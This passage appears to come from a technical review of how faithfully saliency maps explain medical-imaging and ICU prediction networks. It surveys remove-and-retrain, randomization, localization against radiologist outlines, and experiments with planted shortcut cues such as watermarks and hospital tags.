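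Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset*, applied remove-and-retrain to hospital records. MIMIC-IV is a public database from a hospital in Boston. They used the first 24 hours of 43,005 intensive-care stays, with 164 features for each hour, to predict which patients would die in the hospital. They removed between 10% and 100% of the values, retrained each model and measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 for a perfect model and equals the share of patients who died for one that guesses. The table gives the average over all the removal steps, and lower is again better:

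| Order of removal | Recurrent network | Convolutional network | Transformer | Recurrent network with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.615 | 0.605 | 0.662 | 0.669 |
| Gradient | 0.558 | 0.587 | 0.616 | 0.566 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.588 | 0.465 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.551 | 0.581 | 0.578 | 0.475 |
| ArchDetect | 0.369 | 0.446 | 0.379 | 0.382 |

The gradient-based methods did better than random on three of the networks, but only barely on the convolutional one. The last network has built-in attention weights that are supposed to show which features matter, but these weights did worse (0.533) than Integrated Gradients.

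ArchDetect scored clearly best on every network. It sets all the features to zero except one, gives that one the patient's value, and measures how much the output changes relative to the size of the value. Meng's team conclude that its ranking is the most reasonable, but the comparison may have disadvantaged Integrated Gradients, which generally used random baselines while ArchDetect used zero. ArchDetect's ranking also depends less on the individual patient, because all the other features are always zero. When the test follows this ranking, it may therefore remove much the same features from every patient, leaving the new network no patients from whom to learn to use them. That would improve ArchDetect's score for the same reason that the worthless map scores best in Song's example.

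### Comparing maps across networks and similar inputs

Training starts from random weights, so two training runs on the same data give two different networks. A repeatability test compares the maps these two networks give for the same image. A reproducibility test compares the maps of two networks with different designs. A third kind of test uses the same network and changes the input slightly.

Earlier work showed that small, deliberate changes to a photograph can transform its map. But if the gradient differs between two nearly identical images, a faithful gradient map must differ too. Researchers can call the change an error only if they know that the network's behavior has stayed the same. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, describes a test that guarantees this. Researchers shift every input by a constant and adjust the network to keep its outputs the same, so any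 change in the map is unwanted.

Suppose a model's score is 2x and the patient has x = 0.5. The gradient is 2, and gradient times input is 1. If the hospital switches to a scale that adds 1 to every value of x, the patient has x = 1.5 and the adjusted score is 2x − 2, which is still 1. The gradient is still 2, but gradient times input is now 3. Integrated Gradients still gives 1 if the baseline also moves from 0 to 1, but gives 3 if the baseline stays at 0.

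### Studies of X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues combined several of these tests on chest X-rays in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020). They trained networks on 8,646 images to detect pneumothorax (air that has leaked out of the lung) and on 12,039 images to detect pneumonia. They judged eight kinds of map by localization, sensitivity to randomizing the network's weights, repeatability and reproducibility.

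To test localization, Arun's team treated each pixel's attribution as a prediction that the pixel was diseased, and compared these predictions with the marked regions using AUPRC. The best method was XRAI, which divides the image into segments and uses Integrated Gradients to choose the most important ones. For pneumothorax it scored 0.224, compared with 0.404 for a U-Net, a network trained on the outlines themselves. A fixed map, the average of all the outlines in the training and validation data, scored 0.142 when used for every patient, and XRAI was the only saliency method that did significantly better. For pneumonia, XRAI scored 0.519, the fixed map 0.465 and a network trained to draw boxes 0.596. These results do not show whether the maps or the classifiers were at fault. Arun's team note that a chest tube suggests a pneumothorax but often lies mostly outside the marked region, so a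 faithful map of a network that relies on tubes would score badly.

In the randomization test, a method passed if the map from a fully random network was less similar to the original than the trained network's maps of two different patients usually are to each other. The results for five of the methods are:

| Method | Pneumothorax: similarity after randomization | Pneumothorax: must be below | Pneumonia: similarity after randomization | Pneumonia: must be below |
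|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.250 | 0.239 | 0.173 | 0.200 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.306 | 0.239 | 0.230 | 0.212 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.430 | 0.435 | 0.369 | 0.542 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.355 | 0.359 | 0.234 | 0.299 |
| XRAI | 0.814 | 0.631 | 0.723 | 0.646 |

Five of the eight methods failed on pneumothorax and two failed on pneumonia. Some of these results are close to arbitrary, because the margins were smaller than the reported spread of the similarities. On pneumothorax, the gradient failed by 0.011 with a spread of 0.046, and Grad-CAM passed by 0.005 with a spread of 0.106. Guided backpropagation passed on both datasets, unlike in Adebayo's results, but only once every layer was random. XRAI failed much more clearly. It takes its segments from the X-ray, so its maps may keep much of their shape whatever the network has learned.

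This may also be why XRAI was the most repeatable method. Its maps from two networks of the same design had a similarity of 0.643 on pneumothorax and 0.836 on pneumonia. SmoothGrad was the least repeatable, with 0.176 and 0.270. An edge detector would be perfectly repeatable because it ignores the network, so agreement between networks is evidence for a method only if its maps also change when the weights are randomized.

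The similarity of XRAI maps fell to 0.487 and 0.754 when the networks had different designs. Similarity between two U-Nets was much higher on pneumothorax, at 0.976, but both had learned to reproduce the same kind of outline, and most of each picture was probably blank.

Arun and colleagues report that every method failed at least one criterion. This holds even without the comparison to networks trained for localization, because XRAI was the only method to beat the fixed map, and it failed the randomization test on both datasets. They recommend using a network trained for localization to locate abnormalities.

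Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations*, tested six methods on X-rays of the arm, shoulder and hand, with abnormalities such as fractures, arthritis and metal implants. Three radiologists drew boxes around the abnormalities and agreed on the correct answer. The study used the radiologists' own performance as the standard:

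| Criterion | Worst method | Best method | Average radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localization (AUPRC) | 0.438 | 0.590 | 0.816 |
| Repeatability (overlap) | 0.427 | 0.551 | 0.613 |
| Reproducibility (overlap) | 0.250 | 0.502 | 0.613 |

Overlap is the area that two markings share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. Five methods, including XRAI, passed the randomization test, but the smoothed version of Integrated Gradients did not. No method met all four criteria. The best repeatability was not far below the radiologists' figure. That figure is a demanding standard because radiologists know they are all supposed to mark the abnormality, while ordinary training does not require two networks to use the same part of an image.

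### Maps five minutes apart

An intensive-care model makes a new prediction every few minutes, so researchers can compare its maps from one prediction to the next. Yadav and Subbian did this with their circulatory-failure network for two patients who were already in circulatory failure. For each patient, they mapped two predictions made five minutes apart, using both gradient-based methods and methods that hide or shuffle values. The maps changed markedly between the two predictions, although Yadav and Subbian expected the patient's condition to change little in five minutes.

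The evidence is limited. The researchers compared the maps by eye, and two patients are too few to show how common the problem is. The network is meant to predict failure in patients who are not yet in failure, so its output at the chosen moments may mean little. In the gradient-based maps, the current time step also had the highest attributions and the earlier steps were almost blank. When the current step moves forward by five minutes, this column of high attributions moves with it, so a cell-by-cell comparison shows a large change even if the network treats the newest values exactly as before. Summing each variable's attributions over the last hour before comparing the maps would remove much of this effect.

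The almost blank history is a problem for a developer who wants to know which early signs led to an alarm. It may still be correct, since the latest values often contain most of the information about the next few hours. Some of the maps made by hiding or shuffling values wrongly gave importance to measurements taken after the prediction. The network could not have used these measurements because its design blocks information from later steps.

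Yadav and Subbian prefer methods that learn a mask by searching for a set of cells that preserves the prediction. These methods gave smoother maps, with attributions that rose as failure approached. But one of the two methods they recommend explicitly rewards smooth masks during the search, so the smoothness of its maps is not evidence that the network's reliance on the features changes smoothly. A deletion test on both kinds of map would have been more informative.

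### When equally accurate networks get different maps

If two equally good networks get different maps for the same X-ray, both maps could be right, because the networks may use different features. Arun's two pneumothorax networks ranked a patient with the condition above one without it 88.9% and 90.7% of the time, but one could rely mostly on the edge of the collapsed lung and the other mostly on chest tubes. Arun's team acknowledge that the maps need not agree, but they consider some agreement desirable.

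Meng and colleagues compared the 50 features that ArchDetect ranked highest in each of their five models, and any two models shared at least 40. They consider such agreement necessary for the rankings to be correct, based on the stronger assumption that there is only one true set of important features. This assumption may not hold when features are correlated. Lactate was among the top 50 in their most accurate model but not in the other four. ArchDetect may have ranked lactate too low in those four, or the models may have obtained similar information from other measurements, or they may have missed something useful, which would fit their lower accuracy. To help separate these explanations, one could replace the lactate values with a neutral value in each model and measure how much its predictions change.

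The same approach works for images. One can hide the area that the first network's map highlights, run both networks, and then do the same with the second network's map. If each network's score falls more when its own highlighted area is hidden, the maps reflect a real difference between the networks. If hiding each area changes both networks' scores in the same way, the difference between the maps probably comes from the method. Arun's team did not run this test, so we cannot tell from their repeatability results how much of the disagreement was error.

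A real difference of this kind is not a problem for a developer checking one particular network. It matters more to a hospital that replaces its software with a retrained version, because the same X-ray may then get the same diagnosis but a different map. A doctor who reads the map as a picture of the disease could think that something about the patient has changed.

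## Comparisons of maps with regions marked by radiologists

Radiologists can outline a collapsed lung or a tumor on an image, so an obvious test of a saliency map is whether the area it highlights lies inside the outline. Unlike the tests in the last section, this one compares the map with the patient's disease and does not examine the network's behavior.

### Overlap and hit rate

Overlap, also called intersection over union, is the area shared by the heat map's highlighted region and the radiologist's outline, divided by their combined area. The highlighted region is everything on the map above some threshold. The hit rate, which needs no threshold, is the share of images on which the map's hottest point lies inside the outline.

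Suppose a radiologist outlines 20 cm² of pneumonia, and one map's region covers 60 cm², of which 16 cm² lies inside the outline. The region and outline together cover 60 + 20 − 16 = 64 cm², so the overlap is 16/64 = 0.25. A second map's region covers only 20 cm² and shares 8 cm² with the outline, so its overlap is also 0.25 (8/32). If the highest-valued point lies inside the outline on the first map but just outside it on the second, only the first map scores a hit, and the second is counted as a miss.

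A map is less likely to score well on a small finding by either measure. If the highlighted region is three times as large as the radiologist's outline, the overlap cannot exceed one third, even if the region covers the outline completely. A point placed at random has a 25% chance of landing on a heart that fills 25% of the image, but only a 1% chance of landing on a nodule that fills 1% of it.

### Seven methods and two groups of radiologists

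In the best-known comparison, published in 2022, a team at Stanford University tested seven saliency methods on chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on a test set of 668 X-rays, and the team treated their outlines as correct. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each, and their agreement with the first two is the human benchmark. This benchmark matters because many findings have no sharp border. Even for an enlarged heart, where the benchmark radiologists did best, their average overlap with the first two radiologists' outlines was 0.72. The team's outlines are now a public dataset called CheXlocalize. *CheXthought* (2026), a larger dataset of X-ray readings, reports an average overlap of 0.60 between the regions that two readers marked.

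The Stanford team applied Grad-CAM, its variant Grad-CAM++ and Integrated Gradients to three network designs (DenseNet-121, ResNet-152 and Inception-v4). They tested DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation, Eigen-CAM and occlusion on DenseNet-121 alone. Eigen-CAM shows the dominant pattern in a layer's feature maps. Occlusion covers one square of the image at a time and records how the prediction changes. All seven methods were significantly worse than the benchmark radiologists at locating the findings. Grad-CAM with DenseNet-121 was generally the best combination, and the team used it for the detailed comparison.

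Averaged over the ten findings, Grad-CAM's overlap was 24.0% below the benchmark and its hit rate was 29.4% below. These are relative differences, so a map scoring 0.38 where the radiologists scored 0.50 would be 24% worse. The team scored only X-rays where the finding was present and the network had produced a region for it, so mistaken diagnoses don't explain the gap.

Grad-CAM did worst on lung lesions, which are often small. Its overlap on them was 76.2% below the benchmark. Across all findings, overlap was higher for larger ones and lower for elongated or irregular ones. We would expect Grad-CAM's coarse grid to produce this pattern whatever the network had learned.

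Grad-CAM had a significantly higher overlap than the radiologists on two findings, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). On consolidation, the overlap was 128.1% higher. Its hit rate was not significantly higher than theirs on any finding. The higher overlap may be partly due to a difference in drawing style, because a large highlighted area can match a generous outline better than a tight outline does. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, measured both sets of outlines and found that the benchmark radiologists typically drew regions about two thirds as large as those of the first two.

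Support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, gave the most puzzling result. The network recognized them very well, with an AUROC of 0.969, meaning it scored an X-ray with a device higher than one without in about 97% of pairs. But the average overlap was only 0.163, and the hottest point lay on a device just 35.5% of the time, compared with more than 90% for the benchmark radiologists. Tubes and wires are long and thin, so Grad-CAM is bound to outline them poorly, but their shape less easily explains why the hottest point was so often in the wrong place. The team had told the radiologists to leave out ECG wires and stickers on the skin. Very ill patients tend to have these as well as tubes, so the network could have learned to use them. If it did, a map that faithfully highlighted them would have counted as a miss.

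Overlap also rose with the network's confidence, and the team suggest that maps may be safer to use when the network makes a confident positive prediction. Part of this relationship comes from the scoring, because a false alarm has no outline to match and its overlap is therefore zero whatever the map looks like. Confident predictions are right more often, so their average overlap would be higher even if the maps for all correct predictions were equally good.

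The gap in hit rate has since appeared with other networks. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on 520 findings from CheXlocalize. Grad-CAM's hit rate was 57.5% for a DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for a vision transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. The maps changed completely when the team randomized the last layer, so the maps depended on what the networks had learned.

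### How much of the score comes from position and size

Some findings are nearly always in the same place. Arun's team showed that a single fixed map, used for every patient, located pneumonia almost as well as the best saliency method. Qiu later developed a systematic control based on this idea. He drew a box around the hottest region of each map, then shifted the box, placed it at random or centered it in the image, keeping its size the same. If the moved box scores as well as the original, the map's position added no information.

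The test used 984 boxes that radiologists had drawn around eight kinds of finding. By one measure, a fixed box located every enlarged heart, so enlarged hearts could not be used to judge the maps. Grad-CAM reliably beat the best moved box on two to four of the other seven findings, depending on the network and the measure. To check whether the test was too hard, Qiu also applied it to the radiologists in CheXlocalize. Their boxes beat moved copies of themselves on four to seven of the seven or eight findings that could be tested, while Grad-CAM's boxes did so on two or three.

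Results also depend on the threshold used to turn a heat map into a region. With the usual threshold, half of the map's range, 57% of Grad-CAM's boxes had an overlap of at least 0.1 with the radiologist's box, and 12% had an overlap of at least 0.5. Raising the threshold to 65% of the range roughly halved the size of the boxes. The share with an overlap of at least 0.1 hardly changed, but the share with at least 0.5 fell to 5%. Two papers can therefore report quite different localization for the same maps, and comparing them means little unless both state the threshold and the typical box size.

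### Three-dimensional scans

An MRI or CT scan is a stack of slices, so a map has to highlight the right slices and the right place within them. Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues (2025), in *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, compared Grad-CAM maps from a 3D convolutional network with attention maps from their own transformer. The transformer's map weights the attention within each slice by the attention the slice receives, as in Poolpol's breast MRI network.

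A radiologist who did not know which network had produced a map judged 50 maps of each kind for breast cancer, lung nodules and torn knee cartilage. For each one, he answered whether it highlighted the slices that contained the lesion and whether it pointed to the lesion's core:

| Scan | Grad-CAM: right slices | Grad-CAM: core | Attention: right slices | Attention: core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast MRI | 23 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 26 of 50 |
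| Chest CT | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| Knee MRI | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 47 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Total | 37 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 136 of 150 | 57 of 150 |

None of the 150 Grad-CAM maps pointed to the core of a lesion. On knees, this may be because the convolutional network performed poorly, with an AUROC of only 0.69. But it reached 0.91 on breasts and 0.92 on lungs, close to the transformer's 0.94 and 0.95, and its maps still missed the core. Grad-CAM's grid is probably part of the problem, because a 3D network shrinks the scan across slices as well as within them, so one cell can cover many slices.

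The attention maps were much better at finding the right slices, but they still missed the core in 93 of 150 cases. On the knee scans, the maps found the right slices in 47 cases and the tear itself in only 3, although the transformer detected tears fairly well (0.85).

The study changed the network and the type of map at the same time, so it can't separate their effects. It relied on one radiologist's yes-or-no judgments, and the researchers did not measure overlap because they did not have precise outlines of every lesion. Plain attention maps don't depend on the diagnosis, so one that highlighted anything unusual would do well on these scans without explaining the prediction.

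### What a miss or a hit can mean

If a map misses the disease, the map may describe the network poorly, or the network may be using something other than the disease. The Stanford team think it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to tell from localization which has happened. In the worst case they describe, a hospital rejects a good network because a bad map makes it look wrong.

Some networks, such as DenseNet-121, compute a linear score from the averages of their last feature maps. Chapagai and colleagues explain that the values in such a network's Grad-CAM map, before the method drops negative ones, add up to a fixed multiple of the class score, apart from a constant. A highlighted cell outside the radiologist's outline therefore did raise the score, but the map does not show which pixels the cell responded to. One could find out by hiding different parts of the image and running the network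 again.

A map can also locate disease without using the classifier. Qiu made such a map with a separate network, which was trained on X-rays without any diagnoses and compared each patch of an image with the same patch in 1,000 other X-rays. The map showed how unusual each patch was. Its boxes reached an overlap of 0.1 on 54% of the findings, close to Grad-CAM's 57%. The map would look the same for any classifier, so it cannot show what the classifier relied on.

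Multiplying this map by one taken from the classifier raised the figure to 64%, but the gain disappeared when Qiu drew the boxes by a different rule. He then tested faithfulness by covering one square of the X-ray at a time and comparing the changes in the classifier's score with each map. The rank correlation was 0.15 for the combined map and 0.20 for Grad-CAM, so the combined map was less faithful even though it agreed better with the radiologists. Qiu recommends the combined map for finding the lesion but not for explaining the prediction.

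### Training a network to give better maps

Some researchers add a condition on the saliency maps to a network's training. Akter and colleagues did this with their brain-tumor network, using a method called Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency. During training, a program flips or crops each MRI slice. The method rewards the network when the map changes in the same way as the slice (a flipped slice should produce a flipped map) and penalizes it when the maps of different slices look alike. It does not give the network the tumor's location.

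The training improved localization. The map's hottest point lay inside the tumor on 27.24% of slices without it and 36.02% with it, and the share of the map's heat inside the tumor rose from 11.17% to 18.01%. Accuracy hardly changed (93.63% and 94.87%). The improved localization does not necessarily mean that the network relied more on the tumor.

The faithfulness measures don't support this. The new network scored better on the insertion test (0.78 against 0.73, where higher is better), and the old one scored better on the deletion test (0.36 against 0.41, where lower is better). Both scored 0.57 on a third test, which removes whole regions of the image in order of importance. For meningiomas alone, the new network scored better on deletion and the old one on insertion. Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between test groups. The two networks may also respond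 differently to damaged images, which would change the results even if their maps were equally faithful.

A network can tell the tumor types in this dataset apart without seeing the tumor. Wallis and Buvat (2022), in *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, attribute this to the radiologists' choice of which slice of each scan to include. A pituitary tumor, for example, grows at the base of the brain, so a slice chosen to show it also shows the anatomy around it. A network could classify most cases correctly from the surrounding anatomy while its map highlighted the tumor, and neither the accuracy nor the hit rate would reveal this.

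### Where localization is useful

If a map is meant to direct a doctor's eyes to the lesion, localization is the right thing to measure, and the map need not be faithful to the model. A network trained on outlines of lesions will usually locate them better, but outlines are expensive, and a saliency map requires only a diagnosis for each training image.

A developer can also use localization to decide what to investigate, because a map's position can be related to what the network detects. When Chapagai and colleagues tested their DenseNet on CheXlocalize, the hit rate was 54.1% for all the outlined findings and 68.7% for those the network had correctly flagged. For the transformer, however, the rate fell from 36.8% to 15.1%, so the relationship does not hold for every network. If a network classifies well but its maps repeatedly fall outside the lungs, the developer has good reason to hide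 those areas and see whether the predictions change.

Comparing saliency maps with marked regions works better over many images than on one. In *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (2023) trained 20 networks to detect glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve. They counted which parts of the photographs nine saliency methods most often ranked highest. The background around the optic disc was among them, although doctors diagnose glaucoma from the disc itself. A developer can use this count to decide what to test next, but it does not prove that the networks used the background.

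The evidence is much less encouraging for a single patient. Nobody has outlined the disease on a new X-ray, so Chapagai's team used the rougher check of whether the map's heat was concentrated in the chest. They divided the share of heat inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupies. If the chest fills 60% of the image and contains 96% of the heat, the result is 1.6. For the DenseNet, typical values were between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and incorrect positive predictions.

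At two hospitals in Hanoi, 56.6% of this network's positive predictions were wrong. Keeping only the half with the most concentrated maps reduced this to 50.3%, while keeping the half with the most confident predictions reduced it to 42.1%. On the NIH images, selecting by map raised the error rate slightly, from 63.6% to 64.8%. This check can't detect a map that highlights the wrong part of the chest, and a finer check might do better. But a false positive usually occurs because something in the chest resembles the disease, and a faithful map will highlight it.

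## Experiments with artificial cues added to images

Nobody knows exactly what a network uses to make predictions from real X-rays, so nobody knows what a correct saliency map would look like. Researchers can avoid this problem by adding an artificial cue, such as a small tag, to most of the training images that show a disease and to few of the others. To check that the trained network relies on the cue, they add it to new images and see whether the predictions change. They then compare the network's maps with those of a second network that doesn't rely on the cue. If the maps of both networks highlight it, a developer can't use such a map to tell whether a network relies on the cue.

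*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a network that learned from its training images that a white square in one corner means "automobile". The network was right on 98% of test images with the square and 63% of those without it. When the square was present, the hottest point of a pixel-level saliency map fell on it 96% of the time, and the hottest point of Grad-CAM always did. Grad-CAM's hottest point also fell on that corner in 92% of the images without the square, which is reasonable because a missing square is evidence against an automobile. But this was an easy test, since the cue was very strong and always in the same place.

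### The watermark on the horse photographs

Much of the belief that saliency maps can expose shortcuts comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which examined a classifier trained on a popular collection of 9,963 photographs. For some horse pictures, a map made with layer-wise relevance propagation most strongly highlighted a small tag in the lower left corner that named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the classifier's confidence that the picture showed a horse, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from car to horse.

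This classifier was an older type of model, but Lapuschkin's team also trained a neural network on the same photographs. Removing the tag had almost no effect on the network, and its map highlighted the horse and rider. The maps therefore differed between a model that relied on the tag and one that didn't. But they might have differed for other reasons, because the two models work in very different ways and the team used a different version of relevance propagation for each.

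Cutting and pasting the tag proved that the classifier relied on it; the map had only indicated where to cut. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) instead draws its conclusion from a map, in which the watermark on a horse picture was highly relevant for another network. The paper treats this as confirmation that the network uses the watermark.

### Is a highlighted watermark evidence of reliance?

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this inference with 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs. They made three versions of the training data. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark was tied to the label. In the second, half of each had it. The third had no watermarks. The networks ranked new photographs as follows (AUROC):

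| Watermark in training | Tested with the watermark tied to dogs | Tested with it balanced | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied to dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Absent | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The AUROC of the first kind of network fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated a dog, so this kind had clearly learned the shortcut. The performance of the second kind hardly depended on the watermark.

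Clark's team then made maps of every test photograph with and without the watermark. They used Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP (which estimates Shapley values from gradients), two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, and deconvolution, a relative of guided backpropagation. They took absolute values and divided the average attribution of the watermark's pixels by the average over the whole image. A ratio of 2 means that a watermark pixel got twice as much attribution as a typical pixel. They compared five hypotheses about what drives this ratio:

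| Hypothesis | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Information: maps highlight what helps to predict the label | The ratio is highest for networks trained with the tied watermark, even on photographs without it, since its absence suggests a cat |
| Suppression: maps also highlight what a network uses to remove noise | The ratio is nearly as high for the balanced networks, and much lower for those that never saw the watermark |
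| Novelty: maps highlight what a network has not seen before | The ratio is high only for networks that never saw the watermark |
| Salience: maps highlight whatever stands out in the picture | The ratio is high whenever the watermark is present, however the network was trained |
| None of these, or several together | No single pattern |

The average ratios for cat photographs show what happened. The last two rows are for an edge detector:

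| Method | Test photograph | Tied in training | Balanced | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | With watermark | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Integrated Gradients | Without | 1.11 | 1.03 | 1.17 |
| Relevance propagation (αβ version) | With watermark | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Relevance propagation (αβ version) | Without | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.13 |
| Edge detector | With watermark | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
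| Edge detector | Without | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.07 |

This pattern looks most like an effect of the watermark's visual salience. Across all networks, the presence of the watermark in the test photograph explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio (R²), depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been tied or balanced in training explained at most 3%. The maps also looked much like the output of the edge detector.

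Clark and colleagues then reversed how the computer stores brightness, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black. The pictures looked the same and the new networks were about as accurate. But with Gradient SHAP and one version of relevance propagation, adding the watermark now lowered the attribution of its pixels. The same happened with Integrated Gradients for the networks that had seen the watermark in training. This is partly because reversing the scale changed the default baseline of zero from black to white, which is closer to the bright watermark. With deconvolution and the other version of relevance propagation, the watermark still raised the attribution, so these methods seem to respond more to its edges.

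These methods might also highlight a hospital's marker on an X-ray, whether or not the network had learned anything from it, because the marker is usually bright, with sharp edges on a dark background. Clark's team suggest that some apparent successes on brain scans may have a similar explanation, because lesions often stand out from the surrounding tissue.

### How far the result goes

The figure of 3% somewhat understates what the maps show, because it comes from photographs with and without the watermark together, and most of the variation among them comes from whether the watermark is present. Among watermarked cat photographs alone, the published averages and standard errors imply that the training explains about 11% of the variation for Integrated Gradients and 19% for the αβ version of relevance propagation. If one picked a watermarked cat photograph at random for each kind of network,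 the network that relied on the watermark would have the higher Integrated Gradients ratio roughly 70% of the time, which isn't enough to judge a network from one map. Over hundreds of photographs the difference is clear, and every method gave the watermark more attribution, on average, when it had been tied to the label than when it had been balanced.

The watermark's ratios were highest in the networks trained without watermarks, which may not be an error. The AUROC of these networks fell from 0.90 on clean photographs to 0.85 when most of the dogs had a watermark and most of the cats did not. The unfamiliar watermark apparently shifted their scores towards "cat". If so, the map correctly highlights something that affects the score, even though the network never learned to associate the watermark with either animal. Clark and colleagues accept that information and novelty may also play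 some part.

Taking absolute values could hide a difference between the tied and balanced networks. Suppose a watermark has three pixels. Their attributions might be +3, +2 and +1 in a network that treats the watermark as a sign of a dog, and +3, −2 and −1 in a network that uses it as a suppressor, cancelling it out. The absolute values average 2 in both networks, but the signed values average 2 in the first and 0 in the second.

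Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, average the signed attributions over each part of the picture before taking the absolute value, so that opposite signs cancel. They put a watermark in a random corner of zebra photographs and trained networks to tell zebras from horses. Averaged over many images, the watermark's attribution was 0.0135, compared with 0.0051 for the mane and 0.0013 for the hooves. They also compared two networks that recognize activities such as climbing and diving. One was trained on photographs of each activity almost only in its usual surroundings, and the other was also trained on some photographs with different surroundings. The second network's maps gave more weight to the person and generally less to rock and water.

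These results suggest that averaged, signed maps can reflect what a network has learned. They don't prove that the signs explain the difference from Clark's results, because the cues, networks and methods differed too. Recomputing Clark's ratios with signed values would test this more directly.

The study was also limited to one simple network design, with three convolutional layers, and included no medical images. The watermark was a weaker clue than the animal. The watermark alone would give an AUROC of 0.80, while the networks reached 0.90 without it, so even networks that used the watermark could predict better by using the animal as well. Clark's team did not test the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or methods that hide parts of the image.

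### Cues added to X-rays

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) did include saliency methods that hide parts of the image. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays and added one of three cues to between 0% and 100% of the positive training images. The cues were a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, and a slanted strip across the bottom of the image. They measured the share of the cue's pixels that were among the 10% of pixels with the highest attributions. A random map would score about 0.1, and a map that fully highlighted a small cue would score 1.

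SHAP did best of the five methods tested on an ordinary network. The version used hides whole regions of the image and records how the output changes. It was very good at finding the tag but poor at finding the lines, probably because a single region can cover a small tag but not a set of long, thin lines. The gradient-based methods, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, did poorly. Guided backpropagation gave the cue a similar score whether or not the training images had contained it. Attri-Net, a network designed to compute its prediction from a map that people can inspect, had the best balance of results across the cues.

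The comparison with networks trained without the cue is hard to interpret. Sun's team scored only images for which adding the cue changed the prediction, to ensure that the cue mattered. They applied the same rule to these networks and expected a good map to score 0. But if adding the cue changes a network's prediction, the network responds to the cue in that image, and a faithful map could highlight it even if the network never learned to associate the cue with disease.

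Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested for reliance more strictly in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. They then took images that a network had not assigned to the class tied to the cue and added the cue. They counted the network as relying on the cue if it then assigned more than 85% of these images to that class, and as not relying on it if it assigned fewer than 10%.

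They then compared each map with an ideal one that highlights only the cue, using structural similarity (SSIM). The results for X-rays of the hand were:

| Method | Tag, network relies on it | Tag, network does not rely on it | Blur, network relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

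The maps resembled the ideal map more closely when the network relied on the tag, but they still resembled it moderately when the network did not. Adebayo's team conclude that such maps can raise false alarms. Some of the similarity may arise because the ideal map is blank everywhere except at the tag, so any map with large blank areas will partly match it. Even so, a developer who saw only one of these maps would have trouble telling whether the network relied on the tag.

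### Cues spread across the image

All four methods did badly on the blurred background. Even a faithful map might be hard to interpret, because it would highlight a large area without showing that the network relied on the blur.

Clark and colleagues found something similar in a second experiment with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. They darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures in the training data. The networks learned this shortcut, and their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness no longer indicated the label. The team had stored lightness as a separate input, so they could measure its attribution. For every method except deconvolution, lightness received more attribution in bright test pictures and less in dark ones, regardless of what the network had learned.

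Some diffuse cues are also invisible to people. A network can predict a patient's sex from a brain scan, although clinicians generally can't. If more men than women in the training data have a disease, a network may use signs of sex to predict it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by comparing the saliency maps of three networks. The first is the network being tested, the second learns the same diagnosis from data balanced by sex, and the third learns to predict sex. The method divides every image into regions, ranks the regions by average attribution and takes each region's median rank over all test images. If the tested network uses signs of sex, its ranking should resemble that of the sex predictor.

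Two rankings may agree simply because both favor regions that stand out, so the balanced network is included to account for this. Suppose its ranking has a correlation of 0.8 with the tested network's and 0.7 with the sex predictor's. We would then expect a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 between the tested network and the sex predictor just from what they share with the balanced network, and only a higher correlation would suggest a shortcut.

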